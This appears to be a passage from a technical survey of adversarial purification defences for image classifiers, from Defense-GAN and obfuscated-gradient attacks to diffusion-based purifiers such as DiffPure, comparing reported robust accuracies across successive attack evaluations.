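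Carlini and Wagner examined why projection failed in APE-GAN, a similar defence whose restoring network does train on attack examples. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, but the network increased this to 5.8 and made faint lines more visible. A real network thus failed in the same way as the function P above.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the single pass through an autoencoder with an explicit search for the nearest natural-looking image. Their model of natural images is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G turns a short random vector z, called a latent vector, into an image. A discriminator D learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones, while the generator learns to close the gap:

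min over G, max over D:  E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The only labels involved are "real" and "generated", which the training procedure supplies itself. Like MagNet, the method therefore needs neither class labels nor attack examples. After training, the defender discards D and classifies an input x as follows:

1. Draw R random starting values for z.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖².
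3. Keep the vector z* whose image is closest to x.
4. Give G(z*), not x, to the classifier.

Samangouei and colleagues mostly used 200 steps and 10 starts, which took about 0.7 seconds per image. They could also reject inputs whose remaining distance was large.

In principle, searching for the generated image closest to the attacked one avoids the weakness of a learned projection such as an autoencoder, which can send an attacked image anywhere. Suppose that a natural image lies within η of some image the generator can produce, and that the attacker moves the natural image by at most ε. That generated image is then within η + ε of the attacked one. An exact search returns an image at least as close to the attacked one, so by the triangle inequality its result lies within η + 2ε of the original.

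The limit holds only if the search is exact, and gradient descent on this problem often stops at a poor solution. With one start and 100 steps, the protected classifier got only 70% of unaltered MNIST digits right, compared with 99.7% with 20 starts. More steps also raised accuracy on unaltered digits, to 99.6% at 1,600 steps. Under attack, however, accuracy peaked at about 93% with 400 steps and fell to 91% with 1,600, so some of the protection came from stopping early. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

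### Obfuscated gradients

Samangouei and colleagues reported very high accuracy on MNIST under white-box attacks. The simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by ε in a single step. With ε = 0.3, the protected classifiers were 95.6% to 98.9% accurate. Yet accuracy was lower, at 88.4% to 93.6%, when the attacker could not see the system and had to build examples on a substitute model.

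The reported accuracy is higher under white-box attack than under black-box attack, but the true white-box accuracy cannot be higher, because a white-box attacker can also use every black-box attack. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) took this as a sign that the white-box attacks were too weak. To attack the whole system, an attacker has to compute a gradient through all 200 steps of the search, and over that many steps the gradient tends to vanish or explode. Samangouei and colleagues had listed this difficulty as an advantage of the defence.

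Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. A defence obfuscates gradients when its design leaves an attacker's search without a useful direction, even though adversarial examples are still there to find. They identified three causes and gave a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** arise when part of the defence has no derivative or is numerically unstable. The attacker runs the defence as normal but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A purifier g returns an image close to its input, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that it does nothing. The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image g(x) and applies it to x.
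- **Stochastic gradients** arise when the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many of them.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence contains a long loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave alone, and optimises z. The gradient then bypasses the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

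One of the six was PixelDefend, another purifier, which uses a model that generates images pixel by pixel to search for a more probable image within ε of the input. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at an ε of about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 9%, while an adversarially trained classifier in the same study kept 47%. Adding PixelDefend to that classifier did not make it more robust.

### Adversarial examples that the generator can produce

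Against Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues tested the two possible failures separately. The generator's range, meaning the set of all images it can produce, is the defender's version of the data manifold. They first asked whether a perfect projection onto the range would be enough. For each MNIST digit x, they searched for a latent vector that minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier mislabels the image. A perfect projection would leave the resulting image unchanged, because it already lies on the range. The attack succeeded on every digit, in under a minute each. The average distortion was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the unprotected classifier. These figures are L2 lengths divided by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so they correspond to lengths of about 2.1 and 1.5. Even an ideal Defense-GAN would have made the attacker's perturbation only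 1.46 times as long.

The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random vectors and often ends at a different image from the one it received, even when the generator can produce that one exactly. This imperfect projection masked the classifier's mistakes. An attack with BPDA on the real system did better, but still left accuracy at 55%, with distortions of up to 0.0051 per pixel.

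Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, found a way around this. They too searched over latent vectors, but added random noise of a fixed length to G(z) and averaged the attack's objective over 100 noise samples at every step. This favours an image whose whole neighbourhood is misclassified, so the classifier is still likely to be wrong if the defender's search lands slightly off target. With the search settings that Athalye and colleagues used (20,000 steps and 20 starts), accuracy fell to 3%. With the original settings of 200 steps and 10 starts, results varied more from run to run, so they tried several larger amounts of noise for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

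| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step, on a substitute model (Samangouei and colleagues) | L-infinity 0.3 | 88.4–93.6% |
| One step, through the search (Samangouei and colleagues) | L-infinity 0.3 | 95.6–98.9% |
| Iterative, through the search (Samangouei and colleagues) | L2, no fixed limit | 91.6–98.9% |
| BPDA (Athalye and colleagues) | L2 of about 4.0 | 55% |
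| Latent search with added noise (Jalal and colleagues) | L2 of about 4.0 | 3–5% |

An L2 length of 4.0 is large for MNIST. It equals turning 16 black pixels white, and Jalal and colleagues tested their own robust classifier only up to 2.5. The 3% figure therefore does not show how Defense-GAN would do at smaller budgets. However, the attack on a perfect projection had an average length of 2.1, which suggests that a better search would not have fixed Defense-GAN. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats the defence as broken and instead uses generative models to learn the natural variation in a dataset.

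Jalal and colleagues call the general scheme "invert and classify". The defender inverts the generator to find z*, rejects the input if G(z*) is too far away, and otherwise classifies G(z*). Their more general attack on this scheme does not start from a real image at all. It looks for two latent vectors whose images are close together but receive very different outputs from the classifier C:

maximise  loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′)))  subject to  ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

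The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If a natural image and its attacked version are at most ε apart, and the defender accepts only images within η of their projections, the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. The search therefore covers every pair of projections the defender could get, including projections that were poorly searched for. If no such pair produces a large difference, neither failure can do much harm.

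On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, they ran this attack on a gender classifier. The classifier gave different answers for 57% of the pairs that were close enough. None of these pairs changed the output of the complete system, again because the search did not return exactly the image it was given. Many of the pairs combined features of both classes and differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair. Some may be borderline faces with no clear right answer. A generator that varies smoothly has to produce such images between one class and another, whether or not they occur in the data.

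### Adversarial training in latent space

If the classifier makes mistakes on images in the generator's range, it can be trained further on such images. Jalal and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier that had already undergone ordinary adversarial training, then repeated a cycle about ten times. In each cycle, they found 50 pairs of similar generated images that the classifier treated differently, took one training step to bring its answers closer together, and ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. In this experiment, the generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also produce new images from random vectors.

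They argue that searching over latent vectors is easier than searching over all pixels because there are far fewer dimensions. The search can also find weaknesses around images that are not in the training set. Ordinary adversarial training had reached 100% robustness on the training images but levelled off at about 90% on the test images, and the generated pairs were meant to close that gap. The comparison below also includes TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training at the time. All three classifiers were trained with an L2 budget of 1.5 and attacked with 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

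| Training method | Accuracy at L2 1.5 | Accuracy at L2 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 89.87% | 75.90% |
| TRADES | 91.82% | 68.86% |
| With latent-space training | 96.25% | 95.16% |

The last column calls for caution because accuracy under attack fell by only one point when the budget grew by two-thirds, beyond anything used in training. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of obfuscated gradients, since a larger budget should make attacks clearly more successful. Jalal and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, so more varied attacks might find many more errors.

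The method also depends on the quality of the generator. If real images lie far from its range, η has to be large, and the classifier is then trained to give the same answer for images that may really differ. When Jalal and colleagues used too many generated pairs, the classifier could overfit to the generator's flaws and guess at random on real digits. The generator provides a prior about where to look for mistakes, which adversarial training then corrects. Because this training uses attack examples, the method is no longer an unsupervised defence.

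### Projecting hidden layers

The defences so far model the pixels of an image, which is difficult. Lamb and colleagues moved the projection inside the classifier. They expected the data manifold to be flatter in the deeper layers of a network, making it easier to recognise a point that has left it and to send it back. (Some defences for language models similarly project text embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model.)

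Their "fortified" layers are small denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover a clean vector h from a noisy copy. A known result explains why such a network should point back towards the data. If r(h) is the output of an ideal denoising autoencoder trained with noise of variance σ², then as σ approaches zero,

(r(h) − h) / σ²  →  ∇ log p(h)

where p is the probability density of the data. The correction therefore points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. This is guaranteed only close to the data, because training with small noise rarely reaches points further out.

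Lamb and colleagues trained the autoencoders together with the classifier, using adversarial training throughout. The autoencoders had to recover the hidden values of a natural image, both after noise was added and from the hidden values of an attacked version of the image.

| Test | Adversarial training alone | With fortified layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step, ε = 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent, ε = 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
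| CIFAR-10, one step, ε = 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |

On CIFAR-10, an autoencoder applied to the pixels reached only 79.77% accuracy, which supports the decision to use it on hidden layers instead. The defence also passed some checks for obfuscated gradients, because black-box and white-box attacks did about equally well against it and an attack with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero.

However, the gains are small, and the CIFAR-10 attacks took a single step, which is a weak test. A result on MNIST also casts doubt on how much the prior contributed. Without the task that used attacked images, accuracy was 96.46%, almost the same as for adversarial training alone, so nearly all of the improvement came from attack examples rather than from modelling natural data. Lamb and colleagues also found that changing the activation function in an ordinary adversarially trained network raised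 its accuracy to 99.2%, above that of the fortified network, and concluded that the usual baselines had been too weak.

### Restoring images with a self-supervised loss

A purifier does not have to generate images. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, used a test that natural images tend to pass and attacked images tend to fail. The test comes from contrastive learning, a way of learning from unlabelled images. It takes several random crops and recolourings of an image and checks whether a network gives them similar features, compared with the features of other images. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the features of two versions of the same image, the loss for that pair is

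−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ]

where cos measures how closely two feature vectors align, k runs over the versions being compared, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the two versions resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. Mao and colleagues found that attacks on a classifier also raise this loss, although the attacker makes no attempt to do so.

Their defence runs an attack in reverse. Given an input, it takes 40 gradient steps to find a perturbation that lowers the contrastive loss, with an L-infinity budget twice the attacker's, and classifies the result. The small network that computes the loss trains on natural images without labels. It takes its features from the classifier, which in every experiment had already undergone adversarial training, so the restoration was an addition to that defence. The results for their best-performing classifier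 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, were as follows:

| Attack | Classifier alone | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 200 steps | 60.90% | 63.83% |
| AutoAttack | 60.22% | 67.79% |

AutoAttack is the strongest of these attacks against the classifier alone but the weakest against the restored images. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) traces this to how Mao and colleagues ran the test. They made the adversarial images using the classifier alone and then passed them to the full defence. If AutoAttack finds no perturbation that fools the classifier, it returns the original image, so the defence received many unperturbed images. A set of transferred attacks without this behaviour left accuracy at 63.9%, in line with the lowest figure in the table.

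Mao and colleagues also considered an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the restoration and tries to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss low, so that the defence has little to repair. The attack fooled the classifier less often as they gave more weight to keeping the loss low, and they concluded that the attacker does best to ignore the defence. Their theorem guarantees a strict increase only in an upper bound on accuracy, so accuracy itself may not increase.

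Their conclusion covers only one kind of adaptive attack. A low contrastive loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, an image that the classifier gets wrong after restoration. BPDA pursues that goal directly by restoring the image at every step and using the classifier's gradient at the restored image. Mao and colleagues discussed an attack that alternates between restoring and attacking, but set it aside because they expected its gradients to be unstable. The fair comparison is between 60.22% for the classifier alone and 63.83% with restoration, each under the most damaging attack they tried. That is a gain of 3.6 points, which an attack through the restoration step could reduce further.

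## Purifying inputs with diffusion models

A purifier trained only on natural images can send attacked images to the wrong place, as the function P did. Diffusion models reduce this problem because they are trained on natural images with random noise added, which moves each image off the data manifold in all directions. In 2022, a purifier built on such a model appeared to beat the best adversarial training without attack examples or extra labels. Stronger attacks have since removed much of that robustness, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the rest because the purifier's output varies between runs.

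### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model is an image generator built from two processes. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps until only noise is left. The reverse process starts from noise and removes a little at each step until a natural-looking image appears. Let pₜ be the distribution of natural images after noising up to time t, where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The reverse process requires the score

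s(x, t) = ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)

which is the gradient of the log density of the noised images. It points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest.

Nobody can calculate this gradient directly for natural images, but a network can learn it by estimating noise. Training mixes a natural image x₀ with random noise ε to give √α·x₀ + √(1−α)·ε, and penalises the squared error in the network's estimate of ε. The best possible estimate is −√(1−α) times the score. A diffusion model learns the score at every noise level, whereas the guarantee for the denoising autoencoders of Lamb and colleagues held only close to the data.

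In the three-dimensional example, natural data lie in the plane x₃ = 0. After noising, the third coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1−α, so the third component of the score is −x₃/(1−α), which points back to the plane. Noising moves training examples off the plane, where there are no natural data, so a network that behaved like P, turning a displacement in x₃ into a change in x₁, would have a high training loss.

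### DiffPure and the amount of noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which combines a ready-made diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. It treats each input x in three steps:

1. Add noise up to a chosen time t*, giving x(t*) = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε. The number α shrinks as t* grows.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0, which also adds a little fresh noise at each step.
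3. Classify the resulting image, x̂(0).

Choosing t* involves a trade-off, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the object. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes the standard noise schedule, which has 1,000 forward steps with variances rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so t* = 0.1 means 100 steps. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 16/255, or about 0.063.

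| Forward steps | Image multiplied by | Noise per pixel | Perturbation per pixel | Noise ÷ perturbation | Shift of the whole image, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.062 | 1.7 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.059 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.040 | 20 | 2.8 |

After 100 steps, the noise on a typical pixel is more than five times the size of the perturbation. After 300 steps, it is 20 times the size, but it is also stronger than what remains of the image.

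The last column, however, shows that the noise hides the perturbation in each pixel without erasing it from the image. A perturbation is a coordinated pattern over 3,072 values, and its L2 length on this scale is 3.48. Random noise is uncoordinated, and after 100 steps its standard deviation along any single direction is only 0.32. The noised version of an attacked image therefore still lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean of the noised original. Someone who had both images could tell almost without error which of them a noisy copy came from. The reverse process has to remove the pattern by treating it as something that natural images do not contain.

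Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noised natural images and noised attacked images grow steadily more alike as t increases, and they conclude that the noise removes the perturbation. But the theorem does not establish that the two distributions are close at the t* a defender would use.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks was highest at a t* of 0.075. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy rose until 200 forward steps, then fell. Accuracy on unaltered images fell throughout.

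### The case for projection

Supporters of diffusion purification argue that it projects an attacked image back onto the data manifold. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, restate their case in a formula from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues. For an input x, the probability of each possible output x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / 2(1−α) )

The first factor is the density of natural images at x̂, and the second decreases as x̂ gets farther from the input. (Strictly, the distance should be measured from the noised input divided by √α, which varies with the noise drawn.) An output that is still adversarial and off the manifold lies where the density of natural images is very low, so it should almost never occur.

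With 100 forward steps and a full 8/255 perturbation, the second factor makes the original image about 10²³ times less likely than the attacked image. The original is more likely overall only if its natural density is higher by more than this factor, which in 3,072 dimensions is only about 1.017 per dimension. With 300 steps, a density ratio of about 50 is enough, but many other natural images also become plausible outputs, including some of the wrong class.

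The argument does not require the purifier to recover the original image, and there is no guarantee that it will. If δ is the perturbation and x₀ the original, Nie and colleagues prove a bound that we can write as

‖x̂(0) − x₀‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C·√(1/α − 1) + C′·log(1/α)

The constant C depends on the number of pixels and the required confidence, and C′ depends on the size of the score. The second and third terms are both positive, so the bound is tightest when t* = 0 and the purifier does nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image after 100 steps, the first term is at most 3.5, while the second is about 27 at 95% confidence. The purified image may therefore be much further from the original than the attacked image was. DiffPure is better understood as drawing a new natural image from near the input, ideally one of the same class.

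### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images from each dataset. ImageNet, the larger one, has photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the best classifier of the same design in their comparison that was adversarially trained without extra data.

| Classifier and L-infinity budget | DiffPure, unaltered images | DiffPure, under attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
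|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, 8/255 | 90.07% | 71.29% | 66.60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4/255 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure also seemed to protect better than adversarial training against kinds of perturbation not used in training. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a classifier trained against L-infinity attacks was 49.0% accurate under those attacks and 19.2% under L2 attacks of length 1. An ordinary classifier with DiffPure was 70.0% accurate under the L-infinity attacks and 70.9% under the L2 attacks.

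These attacks were adaptive, but they relied on estimated gradients. At t* = 0.1 the purifier runs its network 100 times in a row, and computing the exact gradient through all of these runs takes a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues instead estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards and needs little memory. To check for obfuscated gradients, they also ran an attack that uses no gradients. It left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 85.42%, well above the 70.64% under the gradient attack, so the estimated gradients did help the attack, but the check could not rule out that better gradients would help more.

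### Better gradients

Lee and Kim doubted the adjoint method because its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. They replaced it with direct differentiation through a shortened reverse process. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and one random purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84% with direct ones. The attack was projected gradient descent, with gradients averaged over the purifier's random choices. AutoAttack was weaker with the same gradients, reducing accuracy only to 63.60%.

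BPDA, which had defeated many of the older purifiers, was an even weaker attack and left accuracy at 81.45%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that BPDA assumes a purifier brings attacked images close to clean ones. That assumption fits diffusion purification poorly, because the process may change much of the image.

GDMP, a related defence, pulls the image back towards the input at each reverse step to preserve its content. Under BPDA, accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% with or without this pull. With better gradients, Lee and Kim measured an accuracy of 38.44% without the pull, 24.06% when it used squared pixel differences and 6.88% when it used a measure of structural similarity. Because the input contains the perturbation, pulling the image towards it also preserves the attack.

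They also found that purification made adversarially trained classifiers less robust. Under attack, one such classifier was 69.03% accurate on its own, 58.24% accurate with 100 forward steps of purification and 52.97% accurate with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together.

Lee and Kim then designed a stronger purifier, which cleans each image eight times, with little noise in early rounds and more in later ones, and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. On ImageNet it did slightly better than adversarial training, at 42.15% against 39.11%, but the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 iterations instead of 200.

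Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, reached nearly the same figure for DiffPure with a different method. They attributed DiffPure's apparent strength to gradients that vanish or explode over thousands of network layers, and added an objective that disrupts the reconstruction at intermediate steps, where the gradient passes through fewer layers.

| Test of DiffPure | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
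|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.58% | 64.06% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255, three classifiers | 40.93–44.39% | 28.13–32.81% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are for the smaller of the two classifiers. The loss was 24 points at 8/255 and 11 points at 4/255. So by 2023, DiffPure no longer outperformed adversarial training on the standard CIFAR-10 test.

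### One purification or many

All these tests judged each attacked image by a single purification. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that this understates the risk, because an attacker who fails can submit the same image again and get a new random result. Their stricter rule counts an attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to a wrong answer. They also argued against averaging gradients over every purification, since only some are vulnerable and the others point the attack in unhelpful directions. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ten purifications and the larger classifier, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%, according to figures Kassis and colleagues quote.

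Kassis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) accept the stricter rule but dispute the rest of the diagnosis. In their view, an attack can exploit the purifier itself rather than having to get around it as a fixed filter. The score network is a trained model with exploitable errors, and its output at each step depends on the input. An attacker who follows accurate gradients through the purifier therefore influences the whole reverse path and can make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong. The formula for the projection then no longer applies, because it assumes that the score is correct.

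Their theorem describes this as the attacker optimising the score network's parameters, but an attack changes no weights, so the theorem is best read as a claim about the network's outputs along the path. It does not establish how far an attacker with a given budget can push those outputs. The noise calculation suggests why the problem could still be serious. After 100 steps, a full perturbation still shifts the image by about 10 standard deviations in one direction, and random noise almost never shifts it that far in any one chosen direction. The network may therefore have been trained on few inputs like the attacker's, and its score there could be wrong in the same way as P.

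Kassis and colleagues found faults that made the gradients inaccurate in every earlier implementation they examined. Some averaged over too few random runs. In others, rounding made the time steps used for the gradient slightly different from those used for purification. For guided purifiers such as GDMP, the code left out part of the path through which the input affects the output. Once these faults were corrected, standard AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% with a single purification, close to what Lee and Kim had found.

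The drops were much larger with repeated purification. Kassis and colleagues also proposed a fairer way to use the defence, which is to purify each input several times and return the most common answer. This majority vote is harder to attack because one unlucky purification no longer decides the result. They tested 256 images per dataset, purifying each one ten times for CIFAR-10 and eight times for ImageNet.

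| Purifier and classifier | Budget | Correct in every purification | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 20.70% | 32.83% |

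Kassis and colleagues also reran the specialised attacks with the corrected gradients. Under majority vote on CIFAR-10, DiffHammer beat the standard attack by only three images against DiffPure. It did worse against GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80% for the standard attack. This supports the view that gradient quality mattered more than specialised objectives. The evidence is less clear under the every-purification rule, where DiffHammer left DiffPure with 10.16% accuracy, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attributed this 18-image difference to chance.

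MimicDiffusion is a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the reverse process. No part of the attacked image passes through directly, so the design should be robust if generating natural images is enough for robustness. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but according to Kassis and colleagues, the original test failed to compute meaningful gradients through the guidance. With proper gradients, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and only 2.73% of images were classified correctly in all 128. An attack not limited by a norm budget reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to at most 3.13%.

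### Exact gradients and fresh noise

The every-purification rule, which counts an attack as successful if any purification leads to a wrong answer, can make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose an image gives a wrong answer in 1% of purifications. The chance of at least one error is about 10% in ten purifications, but nearly 100% in 1,000. Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications after each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first success, so an attack had up to 1,000 chances to succeed. This is a reasonable model of a spam filter that anyone can query without limit, but a poor guide to how often a particular attacked image will fool the system.

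In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran attacks with exact gradients, saved the resulting images, and tested them again with fresh noise. To reduce random variation, they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. In a trial on 60 images, the standard deviation of accuracy over three runs was 5.36 points with one purification and 1.67 points with 50.

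On 510 CIFAR-10 images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, DiffPure was 45.69% accurate with one purification and 42.75% accurate when averaging over 50. Averaging raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.00% to 93.33%, but did not help under attack. It makes the classifier give its majority answer more consistently, and for most of these attacked images that answer was wrong.

DiffPure did better when Du and colleagues applied the same procedure to images from DiffAttack. Accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh purification and 61.57% with 50, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported. Some of DiffAttack's successes had depended on noise that happened to favor the attack. The exact-gradient attack still succeeded after the retest, so its result is more reliable than DiffAttack's.

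On ImageNet at 4/255, the averaged accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. These figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by several points, but they are far below the 40.93% and 44.39% reported in the original paper. They are also below the results for the adversarially trained classifiers in that paper's comparison. Lee and Kim had measured 38.71% for DiffPure with the ResNet-50, which suggests that their short ImageNet attack was too weak to support the lead they reported for their own purifier on that dataset.

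Against L2 perturbations of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, however, DiffPure kept most of its robustness. Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 70.00% with one purification and 77.65% with 50, close to the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues first reported. The size of the perturbation may explain this. An L2 length of 0.5 is less than a third of the length of a full 8/255 perturbation, and after 100 forward steps it shifts the image by about 3 standard deviations of the noise instead of 10. The noise therefore hides much of the attack, and averaging over many purifications helps.

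### Purification without randomness

Randomness makes a defence both harder to attack and harder to test, so some researchers have tried to do without it. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, use the score in a search for a nearby image that the diffusion model can reconstruct well. For noise of size σ and a random pattern Ξ, they define the expected reconstruction error of an image x as

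R(x; σ) = E ‖Ξ + σ·s(x + σΞ; σ)‖²

If the model estimates the added noise perfectly, the two terms cancel and R is zero. For small σ, they show that

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² · tr(∇s(x))

where d is the number of pixel values. The second term is smallest where the log density is flat. The third is lowest where the density curves downwards, as it does at a peak. Minimising R therefore moves an image towards a local peak of the density and away from other flat points, such as saddles. Because the learned score has errors that can create false minima, the search also prefers places where R stays low in the whole neighbourhood.

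The search uses noise to estimate R, but Hoang and colleagues fix the noise in advance and assume that the attacker knows it. They also train the classifier on purified images as well as originals. The radius of the search sets the balance between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10:

| Search radius (L2) | Unaltered images | 20-step attack, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
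| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

Under a 200-step attack on 1,000 images, accuracy was 67.9% at the largest radius. This would put the method at about the level of the best adversarial training, although it does not train on attack examples.

Yet both attacks used BPDA, an approximation that has performed poorly against iterative purifiers. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under an attack with better gradients. Du and colleagues found an even larger gap for a purifier based on an energy model, whose accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. Hoang and colleagues used BPDA because the clipping and repeated optimisation in their search make it awkward to differentiate. They compare their 200-step result with the 42.2% reported for DiffPure in *ADBM* (2024), but *ADBM* describes its own attack as using the full gradient. Until someone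 attacks PurSAMERE with the full gradient, its 67.9% is a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### How much of the robustness is randomness?

The results of testing DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are now fairly consistent. Kassis and colleagues tested a larger classifier than those in the other tests.

| Test | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One purification, adjoint gradients | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
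| One purification, gradients through a shortened process | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| One purification, exact gradients | 45.69% | Du and colleagues |
| Average of 50 purifications, exact gradients | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |
| Majority vote of 10, corrected gradients | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Correct in all of 10, corrected gradients | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Attacker knows the noise | 16.8% | Liu and colleagues, quoted by Hoang and colleagues |

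The evidence does not support the original figure, but it does support a robust accuracy of about 40% for a defender who combines the answers from many purifications, each with fresh noise. Two groups reached this result independently, using different attacks and different ways of combining the answers, and the gap between their figures is within the sampling error of a few hundred images. The defense improves on the 0% of an undefended classifier and requires no attack examples. However, it is more than 20 points below adversarial training and needs a lot of computation. At t* = 0.1, a vote over ten purifications takes about 1,000 runs of the diffusion network for a single small picture.

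The last row gives the most direct test of whether DiffPure's robustness comes from projection or randomness. If DiffPure worked mainly by moving images back to the manifold, it should still work when the attacker knows which noise it will draw. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy under this attack fell to 16.8% with the usual random reverse process and to 4.98% with DDIM, a version that normally adds no noise in the reverse process. Lee and Kim had measured 44.77% and 37.15% for the same two versions when the attacker did not know the noise. The studies differ in their details, but together they suggest that between 60% and 90% of the robust accuracy depends on keeping the noise unpredictable.

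Much of the benefit that Nie and colleagues saw from randomness in the reverse process came from disrupting the attack. In their earlier experiment, removing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. When Lee and Kim attacked with better gradients, the gap shrank to about 8 points at 100 forward steps and disappeared at 200.

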